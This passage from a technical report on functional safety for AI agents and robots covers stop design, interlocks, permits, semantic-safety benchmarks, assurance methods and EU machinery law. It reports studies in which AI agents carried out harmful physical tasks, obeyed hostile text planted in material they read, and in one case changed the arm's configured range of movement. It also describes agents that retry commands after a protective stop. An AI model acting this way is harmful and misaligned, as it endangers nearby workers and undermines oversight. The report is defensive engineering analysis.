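| Pouring | The bottle keeps pouring | Bottle upright, arm locked | Arm power for a few seconds |
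| Reaction under way | Heat builds up in the unstirred liquid | Heater off, stirrer and cooling on | Backup power until the reactor is cool |

The last column is the most useful for a reviewer because it lists what can still fail after the stop. The designer should try to empty it. Springs that close the gripper and apply the brakes when power is lost make the second phase fail-passive. A fixed dispenser that shuts by itself could make the third phase fail-passive too. Anything left in the column is part of the safety function and needs a reliability grade.

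If the stop differs between phases, the safety system should detect the machine's current phase without relying on the agent. An agent that reports "driving" while it is pouring would cause the wrong stop. A weight sensor in the gripper, a tilt switch or the position of a valve can identify the phase independently. Where such sensors are impractical, a single safe state that is tolerable in every phase is better than a separate ideal state for each phase, chosen according to the agent's reports.

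This method needs a list of phases, which an open-ended agent does not provide. The site can instead allow only phases for which someone has specified a safe state. If nobody has worked out how to interrupt the heating of a solvent safely, the gateway between the agent and the plant should block the command to switch on the heater.

### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

The simplest stop button for an agent would send it a message telling it to stop. That would fail if the network was down, or if the model was busy with a long computation or misunderstood the message. A VLA may also have already sent the robot a short series of movements, which the robot would still complete. An agent might also conclude that it would be safer to finish the job first. It could be right, but the designer should decide beforehand, for each phase of the job, whether the machine should stop immediately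 or finish first.

A dependable stop acts below the agent, on the motor drives or the power supply, at a point that all the agent's commands must pass through. The stop button and the sensors connect directly to this point. The system can notify the agent afterwards, so that it does not plan as if the machine were still running.

A watchdog checks for the regular signal that many programs send to show they are running, but the signal can continue after the model behind the program has stopped producing sensible output. Giving each command an expiry time is better. If the agent fails after commanding a pump to run for ten seconds, the pump still stops on time instead of running until someone cancels the command. If a process must not stop suddenly, an expired command should put it into the safe state for its current phase.

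An agent differs most from a haul truck at restart, because software agents often retry failed commands. If a protective stop halts a conveyor, the agent may detect that the conveyor is not running and start it again, which amounts to an automatic restart. The safety controller must keep the conveyor stopped however many times the agent tries to start it, and the agent's account must have no access to the reset. After the reset, the system should discard the agent's remaining commands. The trucks in Report No. 286 moved because their last command was still pending, and an agent's old plan may be based on camera images taken before someone walked into the area.

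This principle applies only partly to a humanoid, because the layer below the agent is itself a complicated controller that has to keep working. In the Siemens cell, the software that receives the stop message shares the robot's computer with the balancing controller. Putting a large VLA on the same computer could slow the balancing controller just when the robot relies on it to come to a stop. The balancing controller should have its own processor, and the agent should not be able to change the controller's settings. If one network both chose the task and balanced the robot, there would be no separate controller below it to carry out the stop.

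## Hazards in instructions and tasks that motion limits do not catch

Some instructions are dangerous because of what they mean, however gently the machine carries them out. A haul truck accepts only a few orders, all from one dispatch system, so engineers can work out in advance what each order could do. But a general-purpose agent accepts any sentence from anyone with access, and may also read signs, labels, screens and emails while it works.

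Suppose someone asks a robot arm to clear a bench, and it puts an open bottle of solvent beside a heater. The arm moves slowly, grips lightly, stays inside its geofence and touches nobody, so a runtime monitor that checks speed, force and position would pass every movement. The vapour could still catch fire ten minutes later. Or a plant operator asks a language-model agent to drain the rinse tank, and the agent opens valve 12 instead of valve 21. The valve turns at its normal speed, but hot cleaning solution runs into a channel where someone is working.

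Google DeepMind calls protection against such hazards semantic safety. Its technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes this as covering the innumerable common-sense constraints of working around people. This is difficult for a safety engineer because functional safety starts from a list of hazards, and innumerable constraints cannot be fully listed.

### Hazard recognition in written tests

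Language models can identify many everyday dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which includes questions based on hospital injury reports. Two models of the time scored about 90% on those questions, compared with 49% for random answers.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder successor, ASIMOV-2.0, built from 319 written scenarios, 287 computer-generated videos and 164 images. Each image comes with a limit on the robot's body, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm.

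| Task in ASIMOV-2.0 | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judge how a proposed action would change the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Within half a second in 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Point only to objects that the robot's limits allow | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

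Scores fall as the task moves from describing a danger to responding to it. The timing result is a particular problem for a machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was about 0.75 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time.

Those models date from September 2025, and newer ones do better. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Hansen and Xu report significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe calls to a robot's controls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. Those abilities are closer to what a site needs than the ability to name injuries.

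Hansen and Xu also report that the model halts a humanoid robot when a person is near and resumes work by itself once the area is clear. The robot is only paused, so the halt alone does not make it safe to approach.

### Agents that recognise a hazard and carry on

Models that can recognize a hazard do not reliably avoid it in their plans. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Toshiba with nine language models. The models judged whether a single action was safe in 1,000 cases and separately planned 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato, in scenes with about 12 potential hazards each. They received complete written descriptions of each scene, so errors in visual perception cannot explain the results.

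Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe single actions. When it planned whole tasks without safety advice, 93% of its plans achieved the goal but only 36% did so safely. Worked examples, written guidelines and a self-review raised the share of safe, successful plans to 78%, the best result of any model. Not all of the other 22% risked injury, because some of the hazards were mild, such as leaving a fridge open.

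The gap widens when a model controls a real robot arm. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models five harmful tasks for a two-armed robot. The tasks were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a power bank in water and a screwdriver in a toaster, to pour ammonia and bleach into one cup, and to stab a doll. The researchers changed only how each model took part.

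| Role of the model (robot roles in simulation) | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Gives a user written instructions | 73% |
| Writes a plan after being told it controls a robot | 84% |
| Writes code for the robot | 25% |
| Commands gripper positions from camera images | 19% |
| Does the same with a list of the objects present | 18% |
| Commands joint angles from camera images | 19% |

The object list made no difference, so missing information is not the main explanation. On the physical robot, six models refused 18% of 612 trials with gripper control. Three of them were also tested with direct joint control and refused 41% of those 252 trials. The doll accounts for most of the refusals with gripper control, although stabbing a doll injures nobody. Without the doll, the refusal rate on the physical robot drops to about 8%.

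In the transcripts, the model often misidentified the object, but in other trials it identified the object and did not work out the consequences. Claude Fable 5.1 read both the ammonia and the bleach label in 21 of 22 trials and still attempted to pour in 18 of them. No model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of the 174 runs where it complied with the burner request, though the same models cite these hazards when asked in text. Each task had only one wording, so the exact percentages could change with the phrasing.

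One plausible cause is that the control software never prompts the model to judge whether it should do the task. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) examined a common control program that repeatedly prompts the model for its next movement towards the user's goal and lets it give up only if the goal is impossible. GPT-6 Astra received three harmful household instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, five times each. It refused in none of the 15 trials, completed the task in four and failed in the other 11 because it handled objects poorly.

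Grover then showed the model the opening camera images from the same trials and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. That is encouraging for a check that takes very little effort, but the danger was already clear from the wording of each instruction. Grover also used recorded images rather than a live robot, and did not vary the control program to test the explanation.

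Many workplace hazards are visible only in the scene. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) includes such cases among 36 simulated tasks for agents that control an arm by writing code. In one, a user asks the agent to turn on a switch, which powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. Across three models, no agent refused a task or asked for confirmation, and 72% to 94% of the trials ended in an unsafe state.

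No agent refused, so the trials that did not reach an unsafe state reflect a lack of skill rather than caution. This probably explains why GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe state more often with high reasoning effort (94%) than with low (72%). A site that replaces its model with a more capable one could therefore see more harm from the same bad instructions.

### Instructions planted by other people

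In some of Sun and Zhang's tasks, the user made a harmless request, but material that the agent had to read for the job contained hostile text. The attacks succeeded in 82% to 91% of these tasks, depending on the model and its settings. In one case, the agent changed the arm's configured range of movement, which would affect every later job. That change made the arm less useful, but an agent with the same access might loosen a limit that protects people.

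*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robot models through images, readings of the robot's own position, and training data, as well as language. One widely used training collection combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, which is more than a buyer can realistically check.

Filtering instructions for harmful language does not solve the problem either, because an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous action (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From bits to atoms*). For the risk assessment, an attack differs from a broken part mainly in that an attacker can repeat it at will once it succeeds. An average error rate measured in normal work is therefore a poor guide to how often it will happen.

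### Agents that command plant equipment

An agent can create the same hazards without a robot. Hansen and Xu describe how developers declare a robot's controls as "tools" that the model may call, alongside any other functions they define. They can declare a pump or valve the same way. Sun and Zhang cite Coscientist, a language-model agent from 2023 that planned and carried out chemical experiments by itself. Coscientist worked in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence about process plants, where quantities are larger and other people may be working on the same pipes.

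The most relevant official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners in six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical plant. CISA and its partners warn that models of a process can become less accurate over time and that safety procedures can be bypassed, both risks that functional safety engineers will recognise. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and International Partners Issue Guidance for Secure AI in Infrastructure*, the guidance covers language models and agents as well as other machine learning. Cyber Compliance Watch lists human oversight and continuous testing among the guidance's recommendations.

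Agencies from five of these countries, led by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), followed with *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It deals specifically with agents, but in office IT systems. It recommends that organisations never give an agent broad access to critical systems and use agents only for low-risk tasks, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). A plant that followed this advice could let an agent read data and draft work orders, but would struggle to justify letting it control a reactor directly.

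### Applying a plant's existing defences to an agent

Process plants already have safeguards against wrong commands from human operators. The same safeguards can be used when an agent controls equipment such as a heated mixing tank.

The simplest is the gateway's list of permitted commands, which for this tank would contain only "fill", "stir", "heat" and "drain". A vision-language-action model takes sentences as input, so it needs a list of tasks instead, such as moving a crate from rack A to bench 2. People could still speak freely to a language model, which would choose the closest task on the list and display it for confirmation. The agent would then work much like a haul truck's dispatch system. The site would lose much of the flexibility it wanted from an agent, because someone would have to assess and add every new job.

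An interlock refuses a permitted command when the plant is in the wrong state. For the mixing tank, engineers might write these rules:

| Command | The interlock refuses it if |
|---|---|
| Fill with solvent | The tank is hot or nearly full |
| Heat | The stirrer or the ventilation is off |
| Stop the stirrer | The tank is still hot |
| Drain | The tank is hot or the receiving vessel is not connected |

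These rules work the same way whether the agent made a mistake, misunderstood the operator or followed a planted instruction. They also cover sequences that nobody has reviewed. Twelve commands can form 1,728 sequences of three, but in all of them the heater stays off while the stirrer is stopped. However, the interlock also blocks unusual but legitimate work, such as warming an empty tank to dry it. Plants often give operators a bypass for such cases, and the agent must not have access to it.

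Engineers can sometimes replace a rule that depends on what an object is with a cruder one about position. To keep solvents away from the heater, they could forbid the arm from bringing anything within a metre of the heater while it is on. Ordinary sensors can measure the arm's position and the heater's current, so the system doesn't have to recognise solvents. But this rule also stops the robot from putting a pan on the heater while it is on.

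If both tanks are in an acceptable state, the command list and the interlock will allow a command to open the wrong valve, but a permit to work can prevent it. A permit to work is a written authorisation for one hazardous job that names the equipment, the precautions and the hours. If the permit names valve 21, the gateway rejects a command to open valve 12. The gateway can also reject commands to any equipment on which a person holds a permit, although the padlock is still necessary. The agent must not be able to issue, extend or close a permit. It also can't improvise under one, so if valve 21 sticks, it has to stop and ask.

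Two-person approval suits the few irreversible commands, such as releasing a batch into a drain. Its benefit depends on whether the two people check separately. At the earlier example's rate of 88 dangerous commands a year, one approver who misses 1 in 10 would let about nine through, and two independent approvers would let through about one. If the second approver trusts the first, the number stays close to nine. A second copy of the agent should not count as an approver. Approving every command would be impractical, because 200 commands at one minute each would take more than three hours.

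### The model's own judgement as an extra layer

An interlock covers only conditions that engineers foresaw and installed a sensor for. A model can read the label on a bottle left on the bench that morning, or flag an order to drain a tank that another crew has just filled. These abilities are worth using, and a model separate from the one controlling the machine can do the checking. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes small models that compare a proposed action with the camera view and explain any danger. In its tests, they performed about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

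A site cannot assume that an error rate measured by asking a model questions still applies when the model is choosing movements. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the best scores in CAPSafe, missing 0.8% of the unsafe actions. As a probability of failure on demand, that would be in the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 2. But the score comes from written household scenes with perfect information, and Sun, Leet and colleagues found that changing only the model's role cut refusals from 73% to 19%.

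Jindal and colleagues put too much weight on accuracy when they suggest that closing the gaps in their benchmark will enable AI systems to meet standards such as IEC 61508. A SIL also requires control of systematic failures, and a model's misjudgements are systematic failures that an attacker may be able to trigger. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, makes the related point that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify a system or settle what a robot may do at a particular site.

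At least one supplier's terms rule out SIL credit. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the models' ability to stop when a person enters the work area as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

A cautious model also rejects some safe actions. Gemini 3 Pro rejected about 23% of the safe actions in CAPSafe. At that rate, a robot that proposes 200 safe actions in a shift would stop needlessly about 45 times, and staff would soon look for a way to switch off the check.

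The model should therefore be able to refuse a job or ask a person, but never to release an interlock, extend a permit or restart a machine. The risk calculation should not count the model as reducing risk. The site should ask the model the safety question separately before the first movement, as Grover did, and repeat it whenever a new object or label comes into view, because models rarely reconsider without being asked. In the physical trials by Sun, Leet and colleagues, only 12 of the 214 refusals came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first image.

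## Testing learned components and approving changes to them

A site has to show that its learned components and the protections around them work, and show it again whenever either changes. The simplest evidence is a long record without dangerous failures, but for a demanding target that record takes years to build, and an agent may change every week. Builders therefore need other kinds of evidence, and sites need a way to decide how much evidence each change requires.

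### How many hours would be enough

If dangerous failures occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability has to be 5% or less. That is where the three in the earlier estimate for driverless haulage deaths comes from:

λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so T = 3 ÷ λ

For a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, the machines have to run for 30 million hours without a dangerous failure.

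| Target (dangerous failures per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | 1,000 trucks at 6,000 hours a year | 100 robots at 4,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵, the limit for an ordinary control system | 300,000 | 18 days | 9 months |
| 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, the stop function in the haul-road example | 13 million | 2.2 years | 33 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 5 years | 75 years |

A single dangerous failure along the way raises the 30 million hours to about 47 million.

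The hours count only if the software and the environment stay the same and somebody notices every dangerous failure. If staff notice only half of these failures, the site needs twice as many hours. A person detector's failures are hard to notice because a missed person leaves no trace unless there is an accident or a second sensor catches the error.

Hours without an incident also provide very little evidence about a stop function that nothing has triggered. Counting demands, the occasions when the function needs to act, is better. To show that the function misses no more than 1 vehicle in 500, a mine needs about 1,500 encounters in a row without a miss.

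An update restarts the count of operating hours because a retrained network can fail on images that the old one handled correctly. Moving unchanged software to a new site has a similar effect, since the new site may have more dust, different vehicles or workers in different clothing. The operating hours of the truck's brakes can still count after a software update, as long as the update doesn't change how hard or how often the truck uses them.

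### Why the usual software evidence does not carry over

Developers of conventional safety software don't usually wait for millions of hours either. They link each requirement to the code that meets it and to a test of that code, and other engineers review the code. Coverage tools record which lines and branches the tests ran, so developers can find any code they forgot to test.

A developer can do all of this for a trained network and learn almost nothing about its behaviour. The code does much the same arithmetic for every image, so one test image can run nearly every line. Coverage could be close to 100% before anyone had tried the network on a dusty vehicle. Also, no particular lines of code implement a requirement such as "detect a person within 20 m", because the behaviour depends on millions of weights together.

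It is also harder to limit the effects of a change to a learned component. When a programmer corrects one condition in the stop logic, a reviewer can work out which functions use it. But retraining a network on more pictures of dusty vehicles adjusts weights that it also uses to recognise clean vehicles and people.

Builders of learned components start by defining an operating environment, such as indoor aisles with a level floor and a minimum light level. Data requirements specify what the training and test data must contain to represent that environment. Scenario tests put the trained component in specific situations, especially dangerous ones. A safety case combines the results into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The safety case can still be wrong, but a reviewer can use it to find out which claims depend on which evidence,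 and which claims a change has undermined.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021 for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extended it to controllers that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward.

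The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, without hitting an obstacle or spending long in zones that could damage its load.

1. **Safety scoping.** The team describes the system, its environment and the learned component, and assigns safety requirements to the component. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.
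2. **Safety requirements.** The team restates these in terms that developers can build to. For a person detector, that could mean a maximum rate of missed people. The vehicle's requirements needed no translation, because the learned controller did all the driving.
3. **Data management.** The team sets requirements for the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In reinforcement learning the data usually come from a simulator, so the simulator has to meet them. The developers write plans for training and internal testing. A separate verification team writes its own test plan, which the developers may not see.
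4. **Model learning.** The developers design the reward, train the controller, record their choices and run the internal tests.
5. **Model verification.** The verification team carries out its plan, looking for situations in which the controller fails.
6. **Model deployment.** The team tests the component as part of the complete system and keeps a log of its errors.

At each stage, the team adds an argument and its evidence to the safety case. If a test fails, the team returns to an earlier stage, as happened at stage 5 in the vehicle example.

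| | Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 trials) | Verification, random starts (500 trials) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed every test with random starting positions but missed two requirements when it started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. The verification team had also analysed a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle, built from another 5,000 trials, and found no problem. Only the targeted test revealed the failures, which is a good argument for having a separate team choose the difficult cases.

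The passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps on every mission, but the test results give only an average. With an average of 16 steps, many missions could have exceeded the limit. The developers' success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is above 60%. For the same reason, the 57.6% in the targeted test could have fallen below 60% by chance.

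Two of the printed formulas also have their meaning reversed. One would require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions, and the other would reward it for hitting the obstacle. The results suggest that these are misprints, but a reviewer should check such formulas in the program itself, because a real error of this kind could lead to the wrong behaviour being trained or approved.

AMLAS suits a component with one well-defined job. A builder who downloads a vision-language-action model (VLA) cannot fully complete stage 3, data management, because the supplier has already chosen the pretraining data. The builder can still set requirements for the demonstrations added for a particular robot and have a separate team write the verification plan. With an open-ended agent, the builder also cannot complete stage 1, safety assurance scoping, unless the site gives the agent a fixed list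 of tasks. Any hazard analysis of such an agent has the same problem.

### What the standards for automated vehicles add

Three documents that grew out of work on automated road vehicles fill some of the remaining gaps.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. It was written for events like the truck's slide across its lane on an overwatered ramp, which happened while the truck was operating as designed. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous. Developers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and test in varied conditions to find unknown ones.

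ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this thinking and conventional functional safety to AI components in road vehicles. It covers the component's whole life, including how developers specify and maintain data sets and what they monitor after release.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product has to address, without prescribing a particular design or pass mark. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check whether an assumption in the safety case still holds. At a site with a learned agent, the weekly count of protective stops could be one of these indicators.

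A robot builder can borrow from all three, but following them does not replace compliance with the machinery standards. All three are also written for vehicles whose job is to drive, so a list of road scenarios won't include all the hazards of an agent that might be asked to heat a solvent.

### How mines approve software updates

Mines already have to approve changes to software they cannot inspect. The manufacturer of a haulage system usually supplies an update as a finished program, with limited information about what has changed. Mines therefore test how the trucks behave before an update goes into service. Typically they start with a few trucks in a closed area, move on to part of the mine, and only then update the whole fleet. Keeping the previous version ready lets them return to it if something goes wrong.

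Past incidents are a good source of tests. After each update, a mine could park an empty vehicle behind a driverless truck, then cut and restore the truck's connection to check that it doesn't reverse as one did at Christmas Creek. It could also send a truck from a 60 km/h zone into a 20 km/h zone to check that it slows down in time. The mine should run these tests even if the release notes list only a new screen for the control room, because it has no other way of knowing that the rest of the software is unchanged.

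A staged introduction creates a new risk because trucks running the old and new versions share the roads for a while and may brake or give way differently. Updating all the trucks on one separate haul circuit at a time avoids most of this risk.

Changes to maps and settings need the same care. The water-cart collision followed a change to the roads in the control system, without any new software.

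This approach works fairly well for programmed trucks because most of the program usually stays the same between versions. But with a retrained network, even a manufacturer willing to tell its customers everything could not list every situation where the behaviour had changed.

### An agent that changes every week

A general-purpose agent can change in more ways than a truck, and some of them don't involve a release that anyone could test.

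| What changes | How it can happen | How the site can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier puts a new model behind the same name | Fix the version by contract, or run a stored copy |
| Prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | A supervisor edits a sentence | Keep every version, and require approval for edits |
| Tools | Someone adds a command or widens an account's permissions | Allow only tools on the gateway's approved list |
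| Memory | The agent writes itself a note after a job | Review the notes, or restore an approved copy before each shift |

An agent's memory is the easiest learned component to overlook. If an operator tells the agent that the lid switch on a mixer is faulty, and the agent stores the remark, it may still disregard the switch weeks after a fitter has replaced it. A hard-wired interlock would keep the mixer off while the lid is open, but people may not notice that the agent now tries to start it anyway.

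Weekly changes also limit how low a failure rate a site can claim for its agent. A fleet of 100 robots runs for about 7,700 hours in a week. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the site can say with 95% confidence only that the agent has fewer than one per 2,600 hours. That rate is about 40 times the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for an ordinary control system. Showing that the agent meets the limit would take nine months without changes or dangerous failures. To claim a lower rate than weekly updates allow, a site has to update less often, run more machines or find other evidence.

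Evidence that the protections work can remain valid when the model changes. If the agent can't modify a laser scanner and its stop circuit, a new model doesn't alter them, although the model may trigger them more often or in new situations.

### Sorting changes by what they can reach

Running a full set of tests for every edited sentence would be unworkable, and people would soon find ways around it. A site can instead sort changes by whether they affect a safety function and, if not, by what else they can affect. The following scheme applies the methods described so far to an agent.

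| The change affects | Examples | Before it goes into use |
|---|---|---|
| A safety function | Retrained person detector, new interlock rule, different scanner zone | Repeat the risk assessment and all tests of that function, with a tester who did not make the change; get outside assessment where the law requires it |
| What the machine can do | New command, gripper, material or work area | Extend the hazard analysis, define a safe state for each new phase, test the interlocks against the new command, then run a supervised trial |
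| How the agent uses existing abilities | New model version, edited prompt, new memory | Run a set of hazardous scenarios, including some the developers have not seen; count unsafe commands; start with one machine |
| Nothing that reaches a machine | New layout for a weekly report | Confirm that there is no path to a machine, and record the change |

Whoever classifies a change should trace what it can affect and not rely on its description. For example, an update described as "fewer false alarms from the camera" may also make the camera miss more people. If the site relies on that camera to stop the machine, the update needs the tests for a safety function. If nobody can tell how to classify a change, it should get the stricter tests.

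Changes made at the same time need to be tested in combination, because one can alter the effect of another. For example, a sentence in the prompt that kept the old model away from the heater may not have the same effect on the new model.

Scenario tests are good at catching bad model updates, but they can't show that the agent is reliable enough to protect people. If the agent issues no unsafe commands in 300 hazardous scenarios, this shows only that its rate of unsafe commands in similar scenarios is probably below 1%. If the new version triggers more protective stops than the risk assessment assumed, the update has affected the safety functions.

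Testing a security update before installing it leaves a known weakness open in the meantime. The site can disconnect the agent or run the machine at reduced speed until the tests are finished. Both measures reduce production, which is a reason to automate the test scenarios in advance.

### A proposal for continuous compliance

A site that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline in safety. If every weekly update makes dangerous commands 2% more frequent, no single comparison is likely to reveal the increase, but after a year the commands are 2.8 times as frequent. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes comparing the system with a fixed reference instead. It extends ARC, an earlier proposal for governing deployed robots.

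The reference is the "certified baseline", a range of behaviour and conditions that assessors have approved. The system complies while its distance from that range, which they call delta, is zero or within an agreed tolerance:

Δ(t) = the distance from the system's present state to the nearest point of the certified range

Eide and Holt track deviation in the model, in its tested cognitive abilities, in its performance at work, and in the environment. The response depends on which of these grows. If the robot's behaviour drifts, the site narrows what the robot may do and tests it again. If the environment drifts, for example because a warehouse has changed its layout, the approval is out of date and somebody has to renew or revise it. For agents with memory, whose exact version is always changing, Eide and Holt suggest approving a range of permitted changes in advance, as the US Food and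 Drug Administration allows for medical devices.

Several of the framework's rules would be useful on their own. Restrictions take effect automatically, but only a person can widen what a robot may do. Any confirmed failure becomes a required test at the next certification. A suspended robot returns in steps, first with a person confirming every consequential action, then under full supervision, and then after an audit.

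The framework's weak point is its central measurement, delta. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can calculate it as a single number, and that a site would have to infer it from indirect signals such as output statistics and task performance. They have no data on where to set the thresholds and have not tested the framework on a real or simulated robot. Indirect signals may also miss the failures that matter most. For example, if a detector starts to miss one crouching person in a thousand, its average output will hardly change.

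They also leave open whether withdrawing a robot's authority is a safety function that needs a SIL or performance level. If a site relies on the withdrawal to prevent injuries, it is a safety function by the usual definition, and indirect signals with uncalibrated thresholds could not meet even SIL 1. The proposal is more useful for deciding when to retest than for keeping people safe in the meantime.

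### Outside assessment under the EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, the law determines part of the sorting. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It will probably matter more to factories and warehouses at first, because most driverless haul trucks work outside the EU.

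Manufacturers can declare for themselves that most machines comply, but a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies to such a system if the manufacturer builds it into a machine and doesn't sell it separately.

It is unsettled whether this covers a network that stopped learning before delivery. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does, because the network evolved during training and the results appear in operation. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading. The European Union's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A network that has stopped learning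 can't evolve, but nobody programmed its behaviour, so the recital doesn't settle the question.

The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editorial group had not fully approved its draft on AI safety functions by October 2026.

For now, a learned person detector sold as a separate product probably needs assessment by a notified body, whichever side of the dispute is right. Devices that detect people are on a second list. Manufacturers may assess devices on this list themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised standards under the Machinery Regulation deal with AI yet.

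Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire. However, a product that falls under the new AI or cybersecurity requirements may need a supplementary certificate to cover them.

The Machinery Regulation also supports change control. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any modification to its software or configuration. It must log the safety software versions uploaded after delivery and keep each record for five years after the upload. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if doing so could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

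Self-evolving control systems that operate with some autonomy must also not cause the machine to act beyond "its defined task and movement space". A geofence can enforce the movement space. To show what the defined task is, a manufacturer could point to a fixed task list if the agent has one, but would struggle to do so for a general-purpose agent that accepts any instruction.

### When a change makes the site a manufacturer

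Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine in the course of business takes on the legal duties of its manufacturer, including a new conformity assessment of the affected machinery. The change can be digital, but it counts only if all of these conditions hold:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

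Suppose a warehouse replaces the model in a mobile robot with one from another supplier, and the robot now drives faster. If the warehouse has to add a second scanner and reprogram the safety controller for it, the change is probably substantial, and the warehouse becomes the manufacturer. If the new model only handles goods more roughly and needs no new protection of this kind, the change is not substantial, even if the risk of a dropped load has gone up. The legal test is narrower than the sorting scheme above, so a site should not skip its own tests just because the law doesn't require a new assessment.

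The first condition gives manufacturers an incentive to declare future updates as planned. However, the European Union expects the original risk assessment to address software updates that the manufacturer foresees. A manufacturer can assess in advance a new map format or a detector retrained to a fixed specification, but a statement that "the model will improve from time to time" gives an assessor almost nothing to examine.

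### The 2026 amendment and the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to apply its requirements for high-risk systems directly to machinery. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a part of the Act under which most of those requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

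In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protections uncertain, because standards cannot create rights that the law does not guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and keeps no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The Machinery Regulation does require self-evolving safety systems to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year, but only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, so the rule gives the driver no access to the data.

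The same amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so the two-year wait is not in itself a result of moving machinery. But the requirements for those other products already exist in law, while the ones for machinery still have to be written. If the Commission is late or writes them loosely, machinery will have weaker rules than other products. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, also says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

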